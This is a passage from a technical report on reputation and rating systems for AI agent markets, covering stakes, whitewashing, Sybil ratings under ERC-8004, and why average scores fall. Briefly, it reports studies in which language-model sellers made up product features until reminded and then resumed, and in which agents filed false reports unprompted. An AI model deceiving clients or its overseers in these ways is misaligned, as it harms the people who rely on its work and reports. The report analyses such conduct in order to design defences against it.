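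Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, a = 0.03 and β = 0.9. When score and maturity moved by only 0.1 per cent of the gap per round, temptation rose with reputation if there was no stake. Larger stakes reversed this, and large enough stakes made honesty the better choice everywhere. According to the slow-updating formula, an agent with a perfect score would stay honest until its maturity reached about 0.20 and then cheat. A stake of 8 per cent would prevent this, compared with 61 per cent under the one-round test (own calculation).

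With faster updating, the numerical results diverged from the formula, and temptation could rise in some states and fall in others. The comparison included an updating rate of 0.1, the decay rate in the running example, so a designer whose score updates this fast should solve the full model instead of relying on the simple rule.

The numerical solutions also compare two consequences of cheating. The agent either keeps its identity and gets one very bad rating, or has to start again from almost nothing. Forced restarts generally left fewer states in which cheating was worthwhile. An agent with a perfect score that keeps its identity falls only to 0.9 at an updating rate of 0.1, and its record stays mature. Deterrence through restarts therefore depends on someone noticing the theft and closing the account, because the agent would not choose to restart from such a good position.

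### What stakes cost honest agents

A stake ties up money that the agent could use elsewhere, and small operators may not have the money. In the example, a stake of 37 per cent costs an honest agent 0.018 per unit of volume, or 18 per cent of its fee. If the platform also wrongly forfeits the stake on one honest job in twenty, the agent loses another 18 per cent of its fee (own calculation).

Stakes can also reduce quality. Gatta and colleagues prove that in a market where every agent is honest, a larger stake never increases an agent's effort and may lower it. The extra volume that a better score brings is worth less to an agent that has to deposit more for each unit, so the agent has less reason to work for that score. Effort also tends to fall as an agent's score rises and to increase as its record matures.

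An honest agent bears the cost of tying up its stake in every round, while an agent that cheats forfeits its stake once. If a is larger than 1 − β, the recurring cost outweighs the single loss, so a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-updating limit, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start cheating, but the proof covers only stakes whose cost is below the fee, and Gatta and colleagues leave larger stakes open. An operator can lower the cost by paying interest on stakes.

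### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means leaving an identity with a bad reputation and returning under a new one. If newcomers start with a score of 0.5, an agent at 0.2 gains 0.3 by registering again. Other participants cannot distinguish it from an honest newcomer, so any policy against whitewashers also affects newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

The standard analysis of starting again under a new identity is *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001). According to *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (Gupta and Singh, 2013), it proves that treating every newcomer as a cheat works better than any other fixed policy towards strangers. Under this policy, honest newcomers have to prove themselves before anyone treats them well. Gupta and Singh also cite a result by Feldman and colleagues that this distrust is worthwhile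 only when many participants come and go.

Gupta and Singh's own model shows how severe the distrust of newcomers may have to be. Participants in a file-sharing network serve each other's requests, and those with higher reputations are more likely to get what they ask for. A whitewasher takes what a newcomer can get, never shares, and returns under a new name. With an average reputation of 0.5, participants who share can come out ahead only if newcomers start at 0.036 or less. Newcomers then get about 10 per cent of what they request, compared with 71 per cent for established participants who share (own calculation). The threshold is this low partly because the burden of sharing is almost as large as the benefit.

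In the running example, a free new identity weakens the punishment for cheating. An agent that has just joined with a starting score of R₀ loses nothing it already had if it cheats, because it can register again and be back at R₀. It misses only the improvement that an honest act would have brought. With correct ratings, the smallest reputation weight that keeps every agent honest rises from 0.63 to

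w = 0.63 / (1 − R₀)

That is 1.27 for a starting score of 0.5 (own calculation). If w is only 0.90, the operator can lower the starting score to 0.30 or charge for new identities. A fee of about 0.17 per identity is enough, even if agents cheat several times before each restart. The lower starting score would cost honest newcomers 0.97 each in present value, almost six times as much as the fee, because it reduces their income for many rounds (own calculation).

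A fee can be the kinder policy if newcomers can afford it and the operator knows roughly how much cheating earns. Gupta and Singh point out that the right fee is hard to find and that a high one also drives away honest newcomers. They propose adjusting the starting reputation to the amount of whitewashing in the network, which participants estimate from arrivals and from departures of members with low reputations. However, participants cannot tell whether a member has left for good or come back under another name.

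### Ratings under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agent records, makes new identities very cheap. It went live in January 2026, and by October users had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) in *AgentValve*. The standard has three registries, which Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*:

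- The identity registry gives each agent a token that links to a file about its services. Owners can transfer the token, so a buyer can take over an agent's identity together with its ratings.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Any address can rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it themselves. The registry has no official score. Whoever wants one chooses which reviewers to include, and gets a plain average.
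- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the blockchains they studied.

Owners can easily evade the rule against rating their own agents by submitting ratings from a second address. Multiple identities run by one party are called Sybil identities. Owners can use them to praise their own agents or file false reports against rival agents.

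Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and reputation records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent of those on each chain had a valid file that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
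| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Evidence in this table means the reviewer attached a payment reference or named a task. The standard doesn't require this, and its contracts don't check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. A missing reference doesn't prove that no work took place, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments by the reviewers. They looked for the kind of transfer in USDC, a digital dollar, that is used by x402, a protocol for automatic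 payments between programs. Only 6.2 per cent of the reviewers had ever sent one. That count would miss a client who paid in another way or from another address.

### How far one rating moves an agent

Most agents have very few ratings, between two and seven on average depending on the chain. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m on a scale up to 100, the number of top ratings that lifts its average to a threshold τ is

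k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more top rating to reach 90, and an agent with a hundred such ratings needs 50 (own calculation). Among ratings that appeared to use a 0-to-100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating was enough to bring the median agent to 90 on every chain. For 68 to 88 per cent of agents, five or fewer were enough.

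The registry does not limit ratings to 100. One reviewer may enter a score out of 5 and another an agent's revenue in dollars, and the plain average combines them. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to 0.

A better formula helps only a little when ratings are this cheap. Under the beta rule, the agent with two ratings would need nine top ratings instead of one to reach 0.9, and those nine would cost about 2 cents on Base (own calculation). However, there was little to steal yet. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received $0.70 in total. The study does not establish whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

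### What the flags can show

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked up which address had first sent each reviewer the currency to pay transaction fees. They traced these payments back and flagged reviewers who shared a source, excluding sources that were smart contracts. A shared source is a reasonable sign of a single operator, because someone who creates a hundred addresses has to fund them all.

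The method cannot prove that the same operator controls a group of addresses. Exchanges pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same address, so an exchange's address in the data would make strangers look like a group. An operator who funds each address from a different source would go undetected. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that would be very unlikely for independent clients. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73 per cent of these ratings were scores of 70. In a case on Base involving a smart contract, one operator funded 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses made no further transactions.

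Coordinated ratings are not always meant to raise a score. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Only Ethereum showed clear inflation, which was strongest among agents that offered a service, at 15.9 points. Many ratings on the other two chains may come from programs that fill the registry with activity.

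*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents had 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and that one address submitted 65.8 per cent of the ratings. Liu marks such prolific addresses for screening but states that this is not a finding of malicious behaviour. Common labels on the ratings include "liveness-check", so a prolific reviewer might be a service that tests whether agents respond.

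### Repairs and their costs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on how much one reviewer can contribute. These changes are easy to make but do little to prevent manipulation when an agent has few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough to control the median, and they cost just over a cent in total on Base (own calculation).

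They also recommend that every rating refer to a payment or a confirmed task. This would exclude feedback on free work and require changes to existing payment systems. An operator could also still pay its own agent and get the money back. Of 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment reference, 668 referred to payments into one shared escrow account, which holds money until a job is finished. Xiong and colleagues could not reliably match such payments to the rated agent. Another proposal would limit the combined influence of reviewers with the same source of funds. If that source is an exchange, honest clients who use it would have to share one small allowance. None of these recommendations has been tested.

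Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much money clients can lose. In AgentValve, participants extend trust to each other in fixed amounts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links from buyer to seller can cover it. The payment reserves that trust. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a cheat. Even if the cheat creates thousands of identities that trust each other without limit, honest agents can lose at most 20 units. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit.

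This protection has several costs:

- Someone has to choose the first trusted members, on whom all later trust depends.
- A new seller without connections pays a fee that it never gets back, in return for an equal amount of trust.
- An honest seller cannot receive a payment if no chain of trust is large enough.
- Malicious buyers can use up trust between honest agents by giving bad feedback. The damage is limited to a multiple of what they have paid honest sellers, for example four times as much if chains can have up to five links.
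- Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices, which is a lot for an agent that has earned $0.70 in total. It would be cheaper on a chain with lower fees.

An agent can also build a good reputation in AgentValve in order to exploit it. Good feedback on a payment increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the amount paid. A seller that completes $1,000 of honest work can therefore gain up to $1,000 of trust and later steal that much, so the limit on losses rises with the seller's reputation.

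## Why average reputation falls as interactions continue

Average reputation can fall because agents are behaving worse, but also because the scoring rule lowers scores while conduct stays the same, clients learn more about the agents they deal with, or ratings become less accurate. An operator has to know the cause, because the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if the scoring rule is badly calibrated, harsher penalties push scores down further.

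### A rule that lowers scores by itself

Consider a rule that keeps a share δ of the old score in each round, adds 0.02 for a good rating and subtracts 0.08 for a bad one, within limits of 0 and 1. If a share p of an agent's ratings is good, ratings change its score by an average of

0.02p − 0.08(1 − p) = 0.1p − 0.08

per round. Fading removes (1 − δ)R. The score stops moving, on average, when the two are equal, which gives the resting level

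R = (0.1p − 0.08) / (1 − δ)

The table applies this formula (own calculation).

| Share of good ratings | Resting level at δ = 0.98 | Resting level at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

Each round multiplies the gap between average reputation and its resting level by δ. Suppose all agents start at 0.9 and get 95 per cent good ratings. At δ = 0.95, their average falls to 0.52 after 20 rounds and 0.35 after 50, although their conduct has not changed. If the same agents had started at 0.1, their average would have risen towards 0.30 (own calculation).

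When 80 per cent of ratings are good, gains and losses cancel out, because one bad rating subtracts as much as four good ones add. Fading then removes any remaining score. The average of a real population would stay slightly above zero, at about 0.15 for δ = 0.98, because chance runs of good ratings lift some agents while the floor keeps others from falling below zero (own calculation).

An operator who speeds up forgetting under this rule also has to raise the points per rating to keep the same resting levels. A gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.20 at δ = 0.95 give the same resting levels as a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 0.08 at δ = 0.98.

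In the long run, a moving-average reputation score averages p, the share of good ratings, whatever the decay rate λ. Average reputation can still fall at first if agents start above p. After that, a lasting fall means the share of good ratings has fallen, unless the operator uses different rates for good and bad ratings or fades the scores of idle agents.

Rules in recent papers have the same problem as the first example. Yang and colleagues show that a constant penalty on complaints keeps honest sellers below the top score. In their model, the platform restores a share ρ of the gap between a seller's score and 1 each round and subtracts c times the complaint rate. If satisfied buyers complain by mistake at a rate q, an honest seller's score settles near 1 − cq/ρ. With c = 3 and q = 0.05, this gives 0.70 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 for ρ = 0.2 (own calculation). Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating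 penalties, the reputation of every agent with a constant error rate eventually falls to zero.

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 20 GPT-4 agents over 50 rounds, with five household tasks per round. Each agent's reputation was a moving average that started at 0.5, and agents with better reputations were more likely to get tasks. A simulator decided whether each task succeeded, based on the agent's skills and workload. The success rate rose from 80 to 94 per cent and mean task quality rose from 0.75 to 0.89, but average reputation fell from 0.5 to 0.488.

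The average reputation, below 0.5, is inconsistent with the reported quality of the work, which never averaged below 0.72 in any round. Reputation here is a moving average, which is a weighted mean of the starting value and the scores that enter it. Agents did 12 or 13 tasks each on average, and at λ = 0.1, twelve tasks of average quality would have raised an agent from 0.5 to about 0.73 (own calculation). Either the scores that entered the rule were lower than the reported quality, or the program did not follow the printed formula. Qi and colleagues suggest that balanced task distribution and similar agents kept reputations moderate, but neither would keep the average below 0.5 with work of this quality. The paper also gives two values for the average delay before an agent gets a task, 1.42 and 0.99. Given these inconsistencies, the result is not evidence that conduct worsens over time.

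### Honesty stops paying

In the running example, agents stay honest if the reputation weight w is at least 0.63 and ratings are correct. Honesty can become less profitable than cheating when clients attach less value to the score, the gain from cheating grows, or agents expect less future business.

With a moving average, the decay rate can affect the long-run average score only by changing how agents behave. Suppose honest acts get a good rating 95 per cent of the time and dishonest acts 25 per cent, and the reputation weight (w) is 0.7. Agents are then honest at a decay rate (λ) of 0.5, with an average score of 0.95, but cheat at a decay rate of 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.25 (own calculation).

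With the additive rule, a fall in reputation that starts with the scoring arithmetic can lead agents to cheat. The score cannot go below zero, so cheating cannot lower the score of an agent already at zero. At δ = 0.98 with correct ratings, the reputation weight w must be at least 0.52 to keep an agent with a perfect score honest, but at least 1.97 to make an agent at zero honest (own calculation, with g = 0.3 and β = 0.9 as before).

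Suppose w is 0.8 and every agent is honest with a score of 1. The operator then lowers δ from 0.98 to 0.95 without changing the points per rating. The agents stay honest for 25 rounds while their scores fall to 0.57. At that level cheating becomes the better choice, and six rounds later every score is zero (own calculation). An audit after the collapse would find only cheating, even though the operator's rule change started the fall. The agents would have stayed honest if the operator had also changed the points per rating to 0.05 and 0.20.

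Clients can also make a fall worse by relying less on scores when the average is low, because w then falls along with the average. The following example (own calculation) assumes that w is k times the average score and that agents' gains from cheating are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. Ratings are correct and λ = 0.1. Each step lasts long enough for scores to settle, and agents expect w to stay at its current value.

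| Step | Average score at k = 1.2 | Average score at k = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 |

At k = 1.0, only 7 per cent of agents have a reason to cheat at first. Their low scores reduce w, which gives more agents a reason to cheat, and their low scores reduce w further. Raising k back to 1.2 stops the fall only while average reputation is above 0.59. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, k has to exceed 1.27 to stop it falling further. Agents that foresee the decline would start cheating earlier.

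A falling average can instead strengthen the incentive to be honest if clients stay in the market and compare agents, because a good record is worth more when few agents have one. The downward spiral depends on clients leaving or ignoring the score.

Incentives can also make reputation rise and fall in cycles instead of falling steadily. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, language-model sellers that got a reminder only after their score dropped stopped making up product features, then resumed once the score recovered. Two measurements at different points in such a cycle could look like an upward or downward trend.

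If average reputation falls because agents have lost the incentive to be honest, audits find more dishonest acts by agents that were already in the market, especially on jobs where cheating earns the most. Conduct also improves when the operator raises the reputation weight, w. The remedies are a larger w, a deposit, or another consequence that doesn't depend on clients trusting the score. Harsher score penalties do little to deter agents whose reputation is already near zero.

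### Clients learn what kind of agent they face

Economists often use "reputation" to mean a belief about what kind of agent someone is, which can change even when the computed score doesn't. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2004) proves that a good reputation in this sense cannot last under certain conditions.

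In their model, a long-lived agent serves a new client in each round. It is either committed, meaning that it acts in the same way in every round whatever happens, or normal, meaning that it maximises its own payoff. Its type never changes. Clients see all earlier ratings and all earlier clients' choices, but not what the agent did. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Every rating is possible after every action, so no single rating proves anything.
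- With enough ratings, clients can work out from the frequencies which action the agent has been taking.
- Clients have exactly one best response to the committed type's conduct, and a normal agent facing that response in a single round would do better by acting differently.

Under these assumptions, clients' belief that a normal agent is committed goes to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own).

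The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that clients' belief that the agent is committed settles above zero. If clients still consider both types possible after a very long record, the ratings must look the same under both, because otherwise clients would have told them apart. Clients must therefore expect the normal agent to behave like the committed one, and they respond as they would to a committed agent. The normal agent knows this, and knows that one more rating hardly affects what clients think, so it gains by deviating from the committed conduct. Clients would then be wrong to expect that conduct, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

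Noisy ratings are essential here. If clients saw every action, a single departure from the committed conduct could expose the agent, and that threat could keep it honest forever. With noise, each small lapse does little harm to the agent's reputation, but the lapses together reveal its type.

In the long run, play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which clients know the agent is normal. The agent need not cheat all the time in that equilibrium, because the threat of losing future business can support some good conduct. In an example by Cripps and colleagues, a trusted agent earns 2 per round if it is honest and 3 if it cheats. If the ratings are as noisy as in the running example, a patient agent known to be normal can earn an average of between 1 and 1.93, depending on the equilibrium (own calculation from the paper's formula). Uncertainty about its type guarantees a sufficiently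 patient agent close to 2, but only as an average from the first round onwards, and the advantage is temporary.

### Why a computed score behaves differently

Suppose normal agents cheat in one act out of ten and clients know this. With the same noisy ratings, a normal agent gets 88 per cent good ratings, compared with 95 per cent for an agent that is always honest. A client who reads every rating and starts with a 50 per cent belief that the agent is always honest needs about 120 ratings to lower that belief to 1 per cent. The agent's moving average stays around 0.88 throughout (own calculation), so a fall in a computed average is not an instance of the theorem.

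If the agent cheats half the time, about eight ratings are enough (own calculation). *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) calibrates a model to eBay data and finds that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

If clients start with a correct estimate of the share of committed agents, learning is not expected to change their average belief. Their belief that an agent is committed falls towards 0 for each normal agent and rises towards 1 for each committed agent, but the average over all agents is expected to stay at the true share. This follows from a step in the proof, which shows that clients cannot expect their own belief to rise or fall on average. Learning is expected to lower the average only if clients overestimate the share at first.

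Operators can detect learning from a change in how clients use scores. New ratings affect demand less as records get longer, and clients may pay less for a high score even when scores and audited conduct stay the same. This lowers w, and conduct may worsen later. An operator who looks only at scores would notice the problem late.

### Keeping reputations alive

Cripps and colleagues conclude that models of long-run reputation need something that keeps renewing clients' uncertainty. One way is to limit what clients see. In Ekmekci's *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011), buyers see only the seller's current rating, which has a finite number of levels, and not the full history. With a suitable rating system, there is an equilibrium in which, after every history, the seller earns almost as much as it could by publicly committing to the best conduct.

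The other way is for types to change. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) allows the long-lived player to be replaced at random without clients noticing. Reputation then guarantees the player a minimum payoff at every stage of the game, not just at the start. This minimum can come close to the commitment payoff if the player is patient and replacements are rare.

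Suppose a new agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the identity in each round, and half of all new agents are committed. No matter how long the record is, or how good or bad, a client's belief that the agent is committed can't stay below 0.5 per cent or above 99.5 per cent (own calculation), so new ratings always carry some information.

AI agents fit the second case well, because operators replace the underlying model while keeping the name and the record. An operator who announces every replacement helps clients estimate quality. The reputation incentive may still exist, because clients then have to learn about the new model.

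Both results show that a reputation can last if clients cannot become certain. This supports using limited or fading records when the aim is to motivate agents, but neither result justifies a particular decay rate.

### Ratings become less accurate

With a moving average, the long-run average score is

R = ha + (1 − h)b

where h is the share of honest acts, a is the share of honest acts that get a good rating, and b is the share of dishonest acts that do. The first row of the table gives an average of 0.88. Each of the other rows lowers it to 0.79 (own calculation).

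| Situation | Honest acts (h) | Good ratings for honest acts (a) | Good ratings for dishonest acts (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| Raters misjudge more honest acts | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| One rater in ten gives everyone 0 | 90% | 85.5% | 22.5% |
| Agents cheat more, or more cheats join | 77% | 95% | 25% |

The average score alone can't distinguish these cases. Audits can separate the last row from the others, and following the same agents over time shows whether they changed or whether new agents lowered the average. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes how the mix of agents affects the average in a model where some always help, some never do, and some help only partners in good standing. Average reputation is the mean of the three groups' reputations, weighted by group size, so it falls when the group that never helps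 grows, even if no group's own reputation changes.

Errors can also spread when agents act on them. In the same model, assessors get a reputation wrong with a certain probability. Suppose everyone helps only partners in good standing, everyone sees the same reputations, and 5 per cent of assessments are wrong. If assessors look only at whether an agent helped, average reputation falls from 0.95 towards 0.5, because each agent wrongly given a bad reputation is refused help, and whoever refuses gets a bad reputation too. If assessors count refusing a partner in bad standing as good conduct, the average stays at 0.95 (own calculation). Agents follow the same strategy in both cases, so the remedy is to record why an agent refused a job.

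Malicious reports do more damage when old evidence fades quickly. Konorski's *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* simulates a central register that weighted each report by the reporter's trust value, then sorted agents into a high and a low group and gave the high group a trust value of 1. A quarter of the agents colluded, giving each other full service and full praise while giving honest agents less service. Honest agents based their service on their partners' trust values. The register multiplied a report's weight by a decay factor for each round since the interaction, so a factor of 1 meant no fading.

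When the colluders gave honest agents 89 per cent of the service they had available, the trust values of honest agents fell to zero even without fading. When they gave 51 per cent and the decay factor was 0.8, the register settled on the wrong grouping after round 32, and the colluders ended up with higher trust values than the honest agents. With a decay factor of 0.6, the register could no longer sort the agents, and trust collapsed until agents stopped serving each other.

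Average reputation falls here because of bad ratings, and fast forgetting worsens the fall by leaving the register with too little evidence. Honest agents also serve one another less because they follow a fixed policy of refusing partners with low trust values, not because honesty stops benefiting them. The simulation does not vary how much reputation adds to an agent's payoff. Konorski also proves, using an approximation for large populations, that a dishonest minority can't overtake honest agents without colluding, as long as honest agents give full service to fully trusted partners. An operator with this problem should therefore look for collusion before changing the decay rate.

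Decay can also make ratings less accurate if raters with better scores count for more. Honest agents may lose influence during a break, as Johnson warns, and the less accurate ratings that follow can lower their scores again.

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) gives each agent a fixed probability of making honest statements. The agents tell each other how honest they think the others are, and most have a 10 per cent chance of giving themselves away when they lie. Because each agent's honesty is fixed, any change in reputation comes from what agents report and infer.

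### When ratings rise without better work

On large online markets, average ratings have mostly risen rather than fallen. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent. The published version (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports large increases in average ratings in five marketplaces.

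To find out whether the work had improved, the researchers compared public ratings with other evidence of satisfaction. For ten months the platform also asked employers for a rating that nobody else would see. These private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4 per cent publicly gave that worker four stars or more.

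Ratings also rose among reviews with similar wording. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. They estimate that more than half of the increase in ratings over six years was inflation, with employers giving more stars for the same satisfaction.

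Their explanation is that employers avoid giving bad ratings because these harm the worker. Employers may feel sorry for the worker or fear complaints. As average ratings rise, any given low rating does more harm, so employers become even less willing to give it. When the platform began to publish private ratings as averages over several employers, these ratings started to rise immediately, with little change in the written reviews. Workers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating, so fear of retaliation can't explain the rise. This suggests that employers did not want to harm the workers' prospects.

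Raters become more lenient when a bad rating has bigger consequences, which limits what an operator can achieve by making reputation count for more. In the running example, suppose leniency raises the share of good ratings from 95 to 99 per cent for honest acts and from 25 to 65 per cent for dishonest ones. With 90 per cent honest acts, the average score rises from 0.88 to 0.96. The gap between honest and dishonest conduct shrinks from 0.70 to 0.34, so the weight needed to deter cheating rises from 0.90 to 1.86 (own calculation). A rising average can therefore precede a decline in conduct and hide it. Filippas and colleagues studied human raters, and automated clients that rate by running tests may not be lenient in this way.

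### Finding the cause

An operator can narrow down the cause in three steps. The first is to check the rule, because this takes the least work and needs no new data.

1. **Replay fixed conduct through the rule.** Feed the rule artificial ratings with a constant share of good ones, but use the agents' real starting scores and real idle periods. If the simulated average falls like the real one, the rule is the cause, and its constants or its treatment of idle agents need to change. The share of good ratings in each month is a useful second check because the scoring formula doesn't affect it.

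2. **Compare scores with audited conduct.** Draw a random sample of interactions from before and after the fall, and have the same reviewers judge them without knowing the dates. To detect a drop in honest acts from 90 to 77 per cent with a probability of 80 per cent, each period needs about 125 interactions (own calculation, at the usual 5 per cent significance level). If conduct is unchanged but good ratings have become rarer, the raters are the problem. If conduct is worse, separate agents present in both periods from newcomers. If both conduct and ratings are stable, check whether clients still pay as much for a higher score, because they may have learned to rely on something else.

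3. **Vary the reputation weight.** If the same agents behave worse than before, make the score count for more for a randomly chosen half of them, for example through better access to jobs, and audit both halves. If conduct improves only in that half, the incentive was too weak. If nothing changes, the agents may not respond to their score at all, or their underlying model may have changed. Judge the result by audited conduct, since raters may become more lenient when ratings matter more.

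The first step requires a fixed formula, which some systems lack. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) proposes RepuNet, in which language models update each other's reputations in response to prompts. An operator of such a system would instead have to give the models the same histories at different times and compare their judgements.

Published simulations show little about the combined effect of decay and reputation weight. Konorski varied decay but not the weight, Yue and colleagues varied the weight in their evolutionary model, and Qi and colleagues report no comparison of either. To find out, an operator has to run each decay rate with several weights and record how agents behave as well as their scores.

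## Testing a reputation system with language-model agents

Language models may not respond to incentives as the honesty condition assumes. In Yang and colleagues' study, sellers hardly reacted to a falling score alone, and in Ye and Steinhardt's, some agents filed false reports without being told to. Operators therefore have to test a reputation system with the models that will use it, and they need control conditions because cooperation can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the score.

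### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting language models to cooperate in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The study also includes a Public Goods game with three players, a Trust Game in which one player can invest money with another who may keep the returns, and a Traveler's Dilemma in which players gain by undercutting each other's price.

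Each mechanism changes the game in a different way:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round and see what those partners did in their last three rounds. A richer version of the record also covers the earlier conduct of the partners' own past partners.
- Mediation: players can hand their choice to a mediator with a public rule, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.
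- Contracts: players can agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told them to maximise their own points and, in the repetition and reputation conditions, that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. They ran 15 rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight to match that probability. They ran every combination three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

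In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The averages are from the paper, and we calculated the rows for single games from its payoffs.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, simple record | Reputation, richer record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
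| Public Goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 | 0.695 | 0.801 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, these figures equal the share of cooperative acts. In the Trust Game, they measure only how often the first player invests, because the second player's choice divides the money without changing the total. A figure of 0.67 could therefore occur with any amount of dishonesty by the second player (own calculation).

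On average, reputation with the simple record helped about half as much as repeated play with the same partners. In the Trust Game it helped nearly three quarters as much, but in the Traveler's Dilemma it didn't help at all. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, given the richer record and a high enough chance of further rounds. But everyone always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the models will reach or how the mechanisms will rank.

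The models' choices suggest one reason why reputation did worse. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In a real market, this would reward agents for abandoning even a good record and starting again under a new name. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can undermine cooperation for everyone.

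The richer record did worse than the simple one in all four games of the main experiment, although in theory it should help, because it separates players who defect from players who merely refuse to cooperate with defectors. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did better than the simple record in two of five settings, so the evidence that the extra detail didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

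Mediation and contracts did best on average. Both bind the players before they act, as a deposit does in a reputation system, so operators have reason to test a deposit alongside the score. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more, and cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent under repetition, mediation and contracts. The simulation needs payoffs for fixed match-ups of models, which the reputation games do not produce, so this result does not extend to reputation.

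### Shorter memory and a less certain future

Further tests varied how many past rounds players could see and the chance of another round. The table shows the share of cooperative acts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which we calculated from the reported payoffs.

| Visible rounds | Chance of another round | Repetition | Simple record | Richer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
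| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
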